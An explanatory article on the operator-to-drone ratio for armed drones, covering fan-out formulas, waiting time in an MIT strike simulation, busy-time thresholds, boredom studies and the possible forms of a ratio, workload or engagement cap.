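# How many armed drones one operator can supervise, and whether that number can be capped

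## What it means for one person to supervise many drones

An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that either carries weapons or is itself a weapon, destroying itself when it hits its target. For most of their history, these aircraft have each needed several people to operate them. Armed forces now want one person to be in charge of several drones, or even dozens. The operator-to-platform ratio is the number of drones for which one operator is responsible at one time, written as 1:4 or 1:100, for example. People disagree about how high that ratio can go before the operator no longer really controls the use of force, and whether a rule could keep it below that point.

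### Why armed forces want more drones per person

When the US Air Force flew both the Predator and the Reaper, its main armed drones, one combat air patrol took about 170 people, according to *Apples and Oranges*, an undated item in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Air Force Reserve Command describes a patrol as essentially one aircraft in the air. People from more than 30 career fields supported it, including weather forecasters and mechanics. The Global Hawk, a high-flying surveillance drone, needed about 260 people per patrol, about 160 of them imagery analysts.

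These figures count a whole organisation, so giving an operator four drones instead of one does not divide 170 by four. The mechanics still have four aircraft to repair, and the analysts have more footage to watch. A higher ratio of drones to operators mainly reduces the number of pilots and sensor operators (the crew members who work the cameras and other sensors) needed. *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the Air Force could not meet its staffing targets for either job. There is also a budget argument for a higher ratio. *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that remotely crewed aircraft do not automatically cost less if a force staffs them the way it staffs ordinary ones.

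Even the smallest drone can take up to six people to control and maintain unless it follows a pre-programmed path, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*.

In *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015), DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, described software that would let one person command six or more aircraft, instead of several people operating each one. This was meant partly to reduce staffing, but also to make drones more likely to finish their missions by letting them manage by themselves for a while, since an enemy can jam the radio link that constant remote control depends on. The programme's manager later told DARPA (2019) that procedures in the field still required at least one operator per aircraft.

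In November 2026 the US Department of War announced progress on a more ambitious project, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, which is software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). The programme grew out of a competition worth up to $100 million. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, commanders are to give orders in plain language, and evaluators looked at whether each entry reduced the operator's workload.

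### What the operator does

Much of the job is watching. The operator follows each drone's progress on a map and changes its route when a threat appears or a target moves. Someone has to identify the target, arm and fire the weapon, and then check whether it hit and had the intended effect. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, built a simulator around most of these tasks. The simulated tasks represent the work fairly well, though a real crew would also be talking to lawyers, commanders and ground troops.

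Automation can take over parts of this list, and the part that matters most here is the decision to attack. An engagement is one attack on one target or group of targets. In the scheme DARPA described, the aircraft recommend an action and wait for the human supervisor to approve it, reject it or send them to collect more data. Under management by exception, the machine signals what it is about to do and goes ahead unless the operator vetoes the action within a set time. The two arrangements can look alike on a screen, but if the operator is busy with another drone or has stopped paying attention, the strike goes ahead only under management by exception.

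### Steering, supervising and ordering a swarm

An operator who steers a drone makes small corrections continuously, as a driver does with a car. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use driving to show why one person cannot control several machines this way. A car moves almost only while its driver is attending to it, so nobody can drive two at once. Supervisory control means setting goals for largely automatic machines, watching them and stepping in when needed. Each machine continues its task between interventions, which leaves the operator some attention for the others.

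Real systems combine supervision and manual control within a single flight. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes cargo drones that already supply units at the front. The operator marks an area on a map, software works out routes that avoid collisions, and the drones fly there without satellite navigation. The operator can switch between drones with one click and supervises the group for most of the mission. In the final minutes, the operator steers one drone manually while the others go without attention. The drones take off one after another, which presumably also spaces out their arrivals. If two arrived together, one would have to wait. With armed drones, the decision about whom to kill comes in those final minutes.

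A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate among themselves and can be ordered as a group. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, distinguishes swarms by their internal communication. Fifty drones that attack at the same moment without exchanging information are at most a "proto-swarm". The operator of a true swarm directs all or part of the group and leaves the machines to divide up the work. A central planner may assign the tasks, the drones may settle them by a kind of vote or auction, or each drone may simply react to its neighbours. Swarms without a central planner survive jamming and losses better, but Verbruggen notes that their behaviour is harder to predict.

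Group orders are the only plausible way to reach ratios like 1:100, but they reduce the operator's oversight of each machine. Perkins's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, based on three experiments, found that as a team under group commands grows, the operator sees measurably less of what any one machine is doing and has less power to redirect it. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a search party, but it is harder to justify when each machine carries explosives, because the law of war applies to each individual attack, not to the group's average behaviour.

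### The fan-out formula

In the early 2000s, researchers at Brigham Young University in Utah developed a simple way to estimate how many separate machines under supervisory control one person can handle at an acceptable standard. They had ground robots in mind, and they called this estimated upper limit fan-out.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, began with what happens to a robot when its operator looks away. It carries on for a while, then drifts off course or gets stuck, and its effectiveness declines. Pick a minimum acceptable level of effectiveness, and the time until the robot falls below it is the neglect time. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring that one machine back to the accepted standard. The formula is:

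**Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time**

In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) explain how many robots one operator can supervise by counting the interactions that fit into the time one robot can be left unattended. If three fit, the operator can attend to three other robots while the first runs unattended, for a total of four.

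Suppose a drone can fly for 540 seconds without attention and then needs 60 seconds of it. The full cycle is 600 seconds, and 600 divided by 60 is ten, so one operator can supervise ten such drones. The operator gives each drone a minute in turn. After the tenth, nine minutes have passed since the operator left the first drone, and its neglect time is just running out.

The schedule is possible in theory, but it leaves the operator no idle time. If one interaction takes 90 seconds, every drone after it is attended to 30 seconds late, and the operator has no gap later in the cycle to catch up. If every interaction took 90 seconds, fan-out would drop from ten to seven.

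Neglect time also depends on the standard somebody has chosen, so it is not a fixed property of the aircraft. Crandall and colleagues observe that a higher standard means a shorter neglect time. For a cargo drone, the standard might be that it is still moving towards its destination. For an armed drone, it might be that a person has looked at the target recently enough to know whether a family has walked into the courtyard. Nine minutes without attention could be fine by the first standard but far too long by the second, even with the same drone and software. Any fan-out figure for armed drones therefore depends on a judgement about what is acceptable, and is not much use unless that judgement is stated.

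The machine's surroundings and speed also matter. Olsen and Wood had people race each other, for cash prizes, to find targets in simulated mazes. Each contestant had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers took the average number in motion as the measured fan-out. In a maze with 35 percent obstacles, it was 1.46 for the crudest robots, which stopped at every obstacle, and 5.11 for robots that planned their way around nearby obstacles. When the researchers thinned the obstacles to 22 percent, the planning robots reached 9.09. In another test, they tripled the speed of the crudest robots, and fan-out fell from 2.54 to 0.89, so contestants could not keep even one robot moving all the time. Battlefield drones are very different from these simulated robots, which never crashed, but greater speed and more cluttered surroundings ought to shorten the time an operator can neglect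 a drone too.

### Where the formula stops working

The basic formula holds only if the machines are identical, so that one pair of times describes them all, and independent. Armed missions rarely meet these conditions. Crandall and colleagues count robots as independent only if no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's. The members of a swarm are by definition not independent, because they are meant to share jobs. One could treat the whole swarm as a single machine with its own neglect time, but the formula would then give the number of swarms an operator can supervise and would not show how many drones each swarm may safely contain.

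The last assumption is that the operator never causes a delay. Cummings and Mitchell object that people do cause delays, so they add wait time to the calculation, which is how long a machine that needs the operator goes unattended because the operator is busy or has not noticed. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested the two most common fan-out models and found that both overestimated how many machines people could manage. They trace the error to neglect time, which combines how long a robot can cope alone with how long its operator believes it can. Operators check too often on a capable drone they distrust, which leaves less time for the others, and return too late to a poor drone they trust. It seems safest to treat the basic formula's result as an upper limit that real operators will fall short of, possibly by a wide margin.

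The number of drones also doesn't describe the operator's condition. Three terms do, and the first is *busy time*, the share of a mission that the operator spends on tasks, which researchers call utilization. In the example above, each drone takes up a tenth of the operator's time, so ten drones mean a busy time of 100 percent. In the studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite, performance starts to decline seriously at 70 percent, which is seven drones in this example.

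*Workload* is the mental demand on the operator. Researchers estimate it from the operator's own ratings, body signals such as heart rate, performance, or busy time. Two tasks can keep an operator busy for the same time but differ in workload, such as ten minutes of redrawing routes and ten minutes of deciding whether a man is carrying a rifle or a shovel.

*Situation awareness* is noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Too much work reduces it, because the operator's attention is divided among the drones. Too little work also reduces it, so making the job easy may not secure human control. Verbruggen notes that supervising is less tiring than steering but more boring. An operator who suddenly has to take over needs time to work out what state the machine is in, and without that time the decision will be rushed.

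### Three things a rule could limit

Verbruggen uses "human control" broadly, to mean the extent of human influence on a mission's outcome, and warns that a person can formally decide to strike without exercising much control. The operator may have lost track of the situation, or may accept the machine's recommendation without examining it. A numerical limit would be meant to prevent the conditions in which this happens. It could take three forms.

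A **ratio cap** limits the number of drones per operator. The case for it is that an operator's attention is limited and drones are easy to count. But the ratio seems to be only a rough measure of the demand on the operator. In the maze races, the same person managed nine robots or barely one, depending on the type of robot and the maze.

A **workload cap** limits the operator's busy time or mental load. It more directly addresses failures of human judgement under pressure. But an upper limit alone would do nothing about boredom, and an operator who approves every recommendation without checking it will have low busy time.

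An **engagement cap** limits the number of strikes per operator in a given period to protect time for each decision to use force. A cap of twelve engagements an hour, for example, leaves an average of five minutes for each. The cap does not ensure that the operator spends those minutes on the target, and its effect depends heavily on what counts as one engagement.

The same operation can score high on one of these three measures and low on another. An operator might study an airfield for an hour and then send a swarm of 50 drones against it with one order. The ratio is 1:50, but the busy time may be modest. The number of engagements is one if the airfield counts as a single group of targets, and perhaps dozens if every parked aircraft counts separately. Another operator might supervise four drones, each carrying five small missiles, under management by exception, with a veto window running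 out every 30 seconds. That is 20 strikes in ten minutes. A ratio cap of 1:4 would forbid the attack on the airfield but allow the 20 strikes.

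## Four simulated strike drones and the effect of waiting time

The basic fan-out formula assumes that a drone gets help the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell ran an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to measure how far the estimate drops when drones have to wait for their operator. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) describe the same sessions at greater length in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, which they wrote for the aircraft maker Boeing.

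### The mission

Each participant supervised four identical drones with orders to destroy enemy air defences. Each 30-minute session contained 19 targets, so a strike was due about every 95 seconds. The drones took off with a finished plan that would have met every deadline if nothing changed. At each target, the operator had ten seconds to arm the weapon, then 20 seconds to fire it. A drone that reached a live target circled there until it got an order, even if the firing window had passed.

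During the sessions, new targets and threat areas appeared, messages from intelligence officers cancelled strikes, and drones broke down and had to return to base. Each operator did two sessions, one with seven of these re-planning events and one with 13, some of them less than a minute apart. A simulated superior also sent questions by text chat, such as how many targets were due in the next five minutes. The operator was supposed to answer these when there was time.

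There were twelve participants. Nine were serving officers or officer cadets, and nine had some experience of flying aircraft, but none had operated a military drone. They trained for 90 to 120 minutes and had to reach a minimum standard in a practice mission. Three people then worked at each of four levels of automation:

- **Manual:** a table listed each drone's targets, deadlines and expected arrival times.
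- **Passive:** a colour-coded timeline showed the same information.
- **Active:** the software also highlighted periods when several drones would need the operator at once, and suggested which strikes to postpone.
- **Super-active:** the software armed and fired the weapons under management by exception, with 30 seconds for a veto.

At all four levels, the operator remained responsible for changing the routes and the plan.

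### Three reasons a drone waits

When a new threat area appears on a drone's route, the drone may wait for any of three reasons. The operator may still be working out a way around the threat, may be busy with another drone while this one queues, or may not have noticed the threat. Cummings and Mitchell call the last of these a loss of situation awareness.

The researchers could not observe what an operator was thinking, so they reconstructed each session from mouse clicks, screenshots, the drones' positions and an observer's notes. If the operator had selected the waiting drone, they counted the time as deciding. If the operator was busy elsewhere and went straight to the waiting drone afterwards, they counted it as queueing. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the researchers attributed all remaining waiting time to the operator not noticing the problem. That category would probably also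 include time when an operator saw a problem and chose to leave it.

The waiting time also includes fixed penalties of 30 seconds for each missed target, because people on the ground would have expected a weapon that never came, and 45 seconds for each missed damage check.

### Adding waiting to the formula

The revised formula is:

**Fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1**

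With no waiting, this gives the same answer as the basic formula. Wait time here covers only the time a drone spends queueing for the operator and the time before the operator notices that it needs attention. Decision time is already part of interaction time, so including it here would count it twice.

In the earlier example, a neglect time of 540 seconds and an interaction time of 60 seconds gave a fan-out of ten. If each drone also waits an average of 120 seconds before the operator gets to it, fan-out falls to 540 / (60 + 120) + 1, which is four. Most of that drop comes from the first 60 seconds of waiting, which alone reduces fan-out to 5.5.

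Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time to interaction time because a waiting drone has fallen below the accepted standard and should be getting attention. The operator isn't working on the drone while it waits, so in this example each drone still takes up only one minute of the operator's time in every twelve. Their result is therefore closer to a penalty for leaving drones below standard than to a workable timetable, which the basic formula does give. The size of that penalty is open to argument, since the formula treats a minute of harmless circling the same as a minute under fire. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the consequences of waiting, and that these depend on what is happening at the time.

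### How long the drones waited

When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting time, predicted capacity in the busier session fell by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the level of automation. A drop of that size would reduce the ten drones in the example above to between three and six.

On average, not noticing accounted for 263.7 seconds of waiting, deciding for 81.5 and queueing for 35. These figures are totals for a whole session, not the length of a typical delay. The 2008 article does not make this clear, but Mitchell and colleagues list the figures alongside scores that each session produced only once, and each average multiplied by the 24 sessions gives a whole number of seconds.

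In an average 30-minute session, at least one drone was waiting for its operator for 346 seconds, or about a fifth of the time. This figure counts the time only once when two drones were waiting simultaneously for different reasons. The total ranged from 31 seconds in the best session to 890 seconds in the worst, almost half the session.

The operator's failure to notice a problem accounted for 63 percent of all waiting time in the calmer session and 72 percent in the busier one, though with so few people the increase could be chance. Queueing's share rose from 5 to 11 percent. Unnoticed problems were less frequent than other delays but lasted much longer, probably because a queue moves on when the operator finishes the current task, while an unnoticed problem can continue until somebody happens to look.

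Sessions with more unnoticed waiting also had much lower performance scores, with a correlation of -0.89. Part of this correlation comes from how the two were measured, since a missed target both lowered the score and added to the waiting.

The busier session overloaded some participants, who either gave up on one drone or tried to keep all four going. One operator tried several wrong routes for a drone after a new target appeared, then gave up on it. That drone circled for more than seven minutes and missed its last three targets, while two of the others stayed close to their ideal routes. Another operator, who tried to keep all four going, left one drone circling for almost five minutes, then left a second circling, sent it through a threat area, and missed targets with the remaining two. The other three drones performed much better once this operator stopped trying to hit targets with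 the first.

Each operator was officially assigned four drones but supervised fewer. A cap on the number of drones per operator can't ensure that the operator attends to every one assigned.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that there will always be a limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise, however autonomous the vehicles become, because the person has to stay aware of what is happening. This is plausible, but it goes further than their evidence. The group using management by exception had the least unnoticed waiting of the four, so more automation helped in this experiment. The results suggest a limit for this kind of mission, but they do not show that it would stay the same as the software improves.

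### Why scheduling advice made things worse

In the busier session, the group using the active level had the most waiting time and the lowest scores. The researchers had expected this level to help operators stay aware of the mission, because it warned of busy periods while leaving the decisions to them.

The trouble came from a button that let operators ask for a later strike time. All operators had the button, but only the active group got suggestions for using it. The chance of approval was 1 - e^(-t/450), where t is the number of seconds left before the deadline. That chance was about 12 percent one minute before the deadline, about 50 percent at five minutes, and 86 percent at 15 minutes. Operators knew only that earlier requests were more likely to be approved.

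An operator whose request was refused could ask again. Each request took five seconds to process, during which the operator could not make another. The average session had 11.5 requests, and one had 41. The active group tended to make the most, often persisting until the last possible moment instead of giving up on one target to save the next.

The advice encouraged this because each suggestion removed one busy period but sometimes created another, so there was often something left to fix. Operators began trying to perfect the whole schedule for all four drones, although they needed to deal with the next few minutes. They watched the timeline and neglected the map. In many cases, people in the active and passive groups flew drones straight through threat areas marked on the map. Some also tried to fire because the timeline showed that a strike was due, then found that the drone was circling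 over the wrong target.

*Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* describes the same fixation in operators who received automated recommendations and could negotiate delays. Their display did not show how uncertain its predictions were. When there was little re-planning to do, operators coped about equally well at every level of automation.

In the busier session, the active group's low score differed statistically significantly only from the management-by-exception group's. Mitchell and colleagues also think this result may depend more than their others on how they designed the advice. In a follow-up, Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee tested other scheduling aids in two experiments, with mixed results. Advice about a local problem could produce better performance than advice about the whole schedule. The first experiment shows that software intended to reduce an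 operator's workload can increase it, which the designers did not expect, but it is not an argument against decision aids in general.

### Thirty seconds to veto a strike

In the management-by-exception group, a box appeared on the screen up to 30 seconds before a drone was due to arm or fire its weapon. It showed the target, the planned action and a countdown. The software would arm the weapon only if the drone was at its assigned target within the permitted time, and would fire only if the weapon was also already armed. The operator had to know whether the target was still meant to be destroyed, because these conditions did not cover that.

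This group did best on several measures, including total waiting and performance score, but its predicted capacity still fell by 36 percent once waiting was included. Automatic firing saved some button presses, but the operator still had to notice new threats, reroute drones and act on messages. The group also had little attention to spare. Its members took about as long to answer the chat questions as the manual group, perhaps because it takes effort to keep track of actions they are not carrying out themselves.

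The messages mattered most when they cancelled a strike. Across all 24 sessions, drones destroyed eight targets that operators had been ordered to spare, seven of them in the busier session. Each operator had about three opportunities to make this mistake in the busier session and two in the calmer one, so the error rate was roughly one in five in the busier session and one in 24 in the calmer one.

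The manual group made the most of these errors, and the management-by-exception group made more than the active and passive groups. Manual operators ordered strikes on the wrong target, while management-by-exception operators failed to veto them. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that the operators with a veto had become complacent about the software's firing decisions, and their summary presents the extra errors as a drawback of management by exception. Eight errors are too few to support that comparison, because the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance.

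Operators in this group correctly stopped an arming or firing 13 times, but they used the veto box only five times. The other eight times, they removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues take this as a sign that the operators understood the situation and were not just clicking on boxes. That may be right, but it also means that the veto box was not the main safeguard. The news that would justify a veto arrived in a different window, and an operator who had missed it had no reason to object when the countdown began.

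The MIT experiment tested only a 30-second countdown, so it does not show whether a longer or shorter one would have changed the results. Mitchell and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Heath Ruff and colleagues varied the time limit for people supervising four drones. Shorter limits increased workload and worsened performance. People also tended to carry out the software's planned action themselves before the time ran out. They may have distrusted the automation, or they may have failed to evaluate its recommendations properly. In the second case, a longer limit would not necessarily have led to better decisions.

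### How far the results reach

Only three people used each level of automation, so one unusually good or bad operator could change a group's average considerably. Cummings and Mitchell say the sample size limits how far the results generalise. The evidence for the effect of a busier session is stronger than the evidence for the ranking of the four levels, because all twelve people did both sessions and could be compared with themselves.

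The experiment always used four drones, so the fall of 36 to 67 percent was calculated, not observed by adding drones until people failed. Waiting time also depends on the number of drones. Someone with two drones will seldom have a queue and someone with twelve will probably have a long one, so using waits measured with four drones to predict either case is extrapolation.

Mitchell and colleagues accept that more practice would probably have reduced the waiting, but they expect that operators' failure to notice would still have been the largest part of it. The simulated flights ran about four times faster than real ones, to fit a whole strike into half an hour. The researchers argue that this made up for other simplifications, but it also brought the decisions closer together than they would be in a real mission of the same kind.

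One of those simplifications matters for armed drones. The targets were symbols on a map, so the operator did not have to work out from a camera image whether a vehicle was a missile launcher or a lorry. Adding that task would lengthen interaction time and keep the other drones waiting while the operator studied the image, so it seems unlikely to raise the number of drones one person can handle.

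Operators also need time to reorient themselves when they switch from one drone to another, which the formula leaves unmeasured because the software could not separate it from the rest of the interaction. For these reasons, Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as a way to set an upper limit, and say explicitly that it does not accurately predict how many vehicles a person could control. If the formula gives a result of four, a regulator can conclude at most that more than four drones would be too many for that mission, at that standard and with that software, not that four would be safe.

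### Later versions of the model

A single fan-out figure describes a whole mission, but the MIT participants' workload varied during the session. Their longest queues formed late, when several difficult changes coincided. In *Dynamic Operator Overload* (2014), Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues adapted fan-out into a dynamic model for predicting an operator's workload during supervisory control. A rule based on this approach would depend on whether the operator is overloaded at that moment, instead of how many drones an operator can handle in general.

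Other work dropped the assumption that all the machines are alike. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a simulation in which one operator directs a mixed team of aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles. The operator must protect an asset while facing several enemies at once.

Bush (2015), in *Shared UAV enterprise operator pooling framework (SUAVE)*, questioned whether each drone needs a permanent operator. In his scheme, a fleet shares a pool of operator teams, and each drone gets a team when it needs one. He used queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to compare this with permanent assignment and found that the pool performed better.

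Suppose the example drones' neglect and interaction times vary randomly around averages of 540 and 60 seconds, as simple queueing models assume. If one operator has six drones, a drone that needs help waits about 43 seconds on average. If two operators share twelve, the average wait falls to about 19 seconds, because one operator can help when the other has a queue. A ratio cap would treat the two arrangements as equal, since both have six drones per operator.

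Pooling mainly addresses queueing, however, which was the smallest part of the waiting in the MIT experiment. A free operator cannot help a drone if nobody has noticed its problem, and sharing could make problems more likely to go unnoticed if each operator assumes that a colleague is watching. The operator who takes over also has not followed the drone's mission, and so is poorly placed to approve a strike.

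## Missiles retargeted in flight and the 70 percent busy-time limit

The MIT experiment kept the number of drones at four and measured how long they waited. A limit could also be based on how busy the operator is. Cummings and Mitchell cite three works for the claim that performance declines seriously when an operator is busy more than 70 percent of the time. The one closest to armed drones is Cummings and Guerlain (2007), *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, which deals with missiles that an operator can redirect in flight.

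### Redirecting missiles in flight

The missile is the Tactical Tomahawk, a US Navy weapon that can hit a target more than 1,000 miles away. Operators could not redirect earlier Tomahawks after launch. The newer version accepts a new target in flight, so somebody has to follow the missiles and decide which to divert when the battle changes. This is much like supervising drones that destroy themselves on impact, because both fly themselves and need a person mainly when the plan changes.

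*The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) probably describes the same experiments. The 42 participants, all Navy personnel, worked at two screens. One showed a map and a time bar with each missile's launch time, impact time and remaining fuel. The other had a table called the "decision matrix", which listed the missiles that could still be diverted and the options for each. It also had a chat window that delivered routine information, status reports from the missiles, and orders and questions from superiors.

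A superior might ask in the chat how many missiles would have hit their targets by a certain time, or which missile could reach a given target soonest. Cummings used the time people took to answer as a measure of workload, because someone busy diverting a missile has little attention left for chat, and the correctness of their answers as a measure of situation awareness.

People had a higher workload when diverting missiles than when only monitoring them. Workload also rose, and overall performance fell, as the scenarios became more complex and the number of missiles increased. The accuracy of their answers did not change significantly with workload. Cummings suspects that her questions were not sensitive enough to detect a loss of situation awareness, or that the chat window itself caused some people to lose it.

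In a related experiment, *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions* (Jones and Guerlain, 2004), 42 University of Virginia students were given 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles, with or without the decision matrix. The matrix was useful, but the results did not confirm earlier estimates of how the number of missiles affects performance. Those estimates may still be right, but even for this one weapon, the effect of adding missiles varied too much across similar simulations to set a maximum number.

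### How to compute busy time

Researchers can compute busy time from a log of the operator's tasks. If the log of a 30-minute session shows 14 retargetings of one minute each, ten chat replies of 30 seconds each, and two minutes of other work, the operator was busy for 21 minutes, or 70 percent of the session. When two tasks overlap, researchers have to count the shared time only once, or the total will be too high.

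It is hard to determine when a task begins. Cummings and Mitchell's definition covers perceiving and thinking as well as acting, but a computer log mostly records clicks. If the operator in this example studied the map for 20 seconds before the first click of each retargeting, the true busy time would be about 86 percent. Two laboratories could therefore report different busy times for the same session, and a threshold from one would apply to the other only if both used the same counting rules.

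An average can also hide a dangerous stretch. An operator who is busy without a break for ten minutes and then 55 percent busy for the next 20 averages 70 percent over the half hour, the same as an operator whose work is spread evenly.

Busy time also doesn't distinguish useful work from distraction. In the Tomahawk experiments, Cummings repeatedly told participants that retargeting missiles came first and answering questions last, but many still answered every question in the chat window before turning to an urgent retargeting. She classed participants as "chatty" if they were still replying to a message ten seconds after being notified of a retargeting, and found that chatty participants had lower overall scores.

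The correlation was -0.29, so this habit accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation in scores. The correlation also arises partly from how the score was calculated, because it included decision time and anyone who finished the chat first would decide later. Cummings treats the analysis as exploratory because she had not planned it in advance. But it illustrates a weakness of busy time as a measure, because an operator counts as fully busy while typing a reply even if a missile is flying towards the wrong target.

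The opposite error, taking low busy time as a sign that all is well when the operator has missed a problem, may matter more. Most of the waiting in the MIT experiment came from unnoticed problems, and Cummings and Mitchell describe it as time when the operator was not engaged in any other task. A busy-time log would record those minutes as idle, and the operator would look less busy while a drone circled or flew into a threat area.

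### Where the 70 percent figure comes from

Besides the missile study, Cummings and Mitchell cite Rouse's 1983 book on engineering models of how people work with machines, and Schmidt's 1978 article applying queueing theory to air traffic controllers' workload. This is a narrow base for a general rule. Cummings co-wrote both the missile study and the article that cites it, so the two are not independent. Air traffic controllers direct aircraft that have their own pilots, and the Tomahawk operators chose among targets on a map. Neither job involves studying live video to decide whether to kill the people in it.

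Queueing theory explains why trouble should start well before busy time reaches 100 percent. Suppose tasks arrive at random and vary in length, averaging one minute, and the operator handles them one at a time in order of arrival. In the simplest model, the average wait before a task begins is the average task length multiplied by busy time / (1 - busy time), with busy time written as a fraction.

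| Busy time | Average wait before a one-minute task begins |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 minute |
| 70% | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| 80% | 4 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 95% | 19 minutes |

The average wait nearly quadruples as busy time rises from 70 to 90 percent, so 70 percent is a sensible place to start worrying, although the model has no sudden break there. In this example, the limit should be 50 percent if a drone can safely wait one minute on average, but could be 80 percent if it can wait four. Longer tasks also mean longer waits, and with three-minute tasks the average wait at 70 percent is seven minutes.

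This model also assumes the operator always works at the same speed and never makes a mistake. It can predict how late a decision will be, but not whether the operator will rush it or approve a bad recommendation. Only experiments with people can show that, and the result probably depends on the task. In the MIT experiment, the number of re-planning events affected waiting so much that Cummings and Mitchell urge caution in applying specific results to other domains. The same caution should apply to the 70 percent figure, which seems best treated as a warning level that a force would have to test for each system rather than as a property of the human mind.

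Researchers also still disagree about how many vehicles one person can supervise. According to *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, a journal article about automated road vehicles, two decades of research have produced estimates from two to 12 vehicles per person. Cummings and Mitchell reported almost the same range, one to 12, for simulated aircraft in 2008. The road-vehicle article attributes the inconsistency to earlier studies that mixed monitoring with direct interaction, which varied in complexity and length. Its experiment therefore separated the two and had 24 people monitor three to nine simulated vehicles in a suburban setting. The distinction also matters for the 70 percent figure, because a log that counts only interactions will underestimate people's workload if monitoring alone is highly demanding.

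Breslow and colleagues built a dynamic model that uses the time available and where the operator is looking, measured with an eye tracker, instead of a fixed threshold. When the system warned operators of a threat they were about to miss, simulated drones in hazard areas took half as much damage as in sessions without warnings. Eye tracking can reveal that an operator is neglecting a drone even when their busy time looks acceptable, but an operator can look at a drone without understanding its situation.

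### Why the same number of missiles can be easy or impossible

If every missile needs similar attention, busy time is the number of missiles multiplied by the minutes each decision takes, divided by the minutes between decisions for any one missile. The following invented figures show how little the number of missiles alone determines busy time.

| Missiles | Each needs a decision every | Each decision takes | Busy time |
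|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 60 minutes | 1 minute | 27% |
| 12 | 30 minutes | 1 minute | 40% |
| 12 | 30 minutes | 2 minutes | 80% |
| 12 | 10 minutes | 1 minute | 120% |
| 4 | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 80% |

An operator supervising 12 missiles is free for more than half the time if each missile needs a one-minute decision every half hour. If each needs one every ten minutes, the operator would have 72 minutes of work every hour, so some missiles would get no decision at all. Four missiles that need frequent decisions are more work than 16 that rarely need one. Doubling the time per decision adds as much work as doubling the number of missiles, so a rule that requires operators to study each target more carefully would reduce the number of missiles they can supervise.

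Timing can make even a light load unmanageable. Suppose 12 missiles each need a one-minute decision once an hour, which gives a busy time of only 20 percent. If the enemy moves an air defence battery and all 12 need diverting at once, the last missile waits 11 minutes. A missile less than 11 minutes from its target may arrive before the operator gets to it. Events like this are likely in war, because one change on the ground can upset the plan for every weapon in the area.

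An American defence intelligence paper, *Cognitive Limits on Simultaneous Control of Multiple Unmanned Spacecraft*, also says the maximum depends heavily on how complex the piloting and mission tasks are. It gives a limit of 16 craft for simple tasks, based on work in air traffic control and remote piloting. Quoting that number as evidence that one person can control 16 armed drones would be misleading without mentioning that it applies only to simple tasks.

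### Four hours with little to do

As drones become more automated, decisions may become so rare that overload is no longer the main problem. Drone operators already report significant boredom, according to Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues (2013) in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*. In their experiment, people supervised several simulated vehicles for four hours. The software scheduled the vehicles' work, sometimes imperfectly, and needed human input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the condition.

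That comes to about 24, 12 or 8 inputs in the whole session. If each took a minute, busy time would be 10 percent, 5 percent or about 3 percent. All three are far below 70 percent, so a rule with only an upper limit would allow them.

On average, the participants were distracted for almost half the time, and they became less able to keep their attention on the task over the four hours. But they also generally responded to events faster as time went on, perhaps because they had become used to the software. The experiment therefore does not show that boredom steadily slows people down.

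The effect on performance was also mixed. The best performer spent most of the session concentrating on the simulation or dividing attention between it and something else. The second-best scored only 1 percent lower despite being distracted for almost a third of the time. This person checked back periodically, just enough to help the software when necessary. Most of the five best performers were distracted for about a third of the session or more. Mastracchio and colleagues conclude that people can manage distraction if they switch their attention efficiently.

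MIT News reported that the study showed operators were less bored and performed better with a little distraction, which is a stronger claim than the results justify. The best performer was mostly attentive, and people chose how much to look away. Those who could look away without doing worse may have been better at the task to begin with.

Whether an operator can safely look away and come back also depends on what can go wrong in the meantime. A vehicle with an inefficient schedule can usually wait a few minutes for a correction, but a strike under management by exception goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it in time. Suppose an operator is distracted for five minutes in every 15, and no alarm calls them back. If 30-second veto windows open at random times, about 30 percent of them will open and close while the operator is looking elsewhere. The same operator might still do well in the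 boredom experiment.

### A minimum as well as a maximum

These results suggest that workload limits may need to include a minimum as well as a maximum. An operator with almost nothing to do may not be following events, and may then have to decide on a strike within seconds.

It is unclear where the floor should be. Mastracchio and colleagues compared only three light workloads, so their results cannot show what moderate workload would have kept people attentive. A single figure is also hard to defend because people differ. One person seems to have coped by concentrating and another by looking away at regular intervals, and their scores were almost the same.

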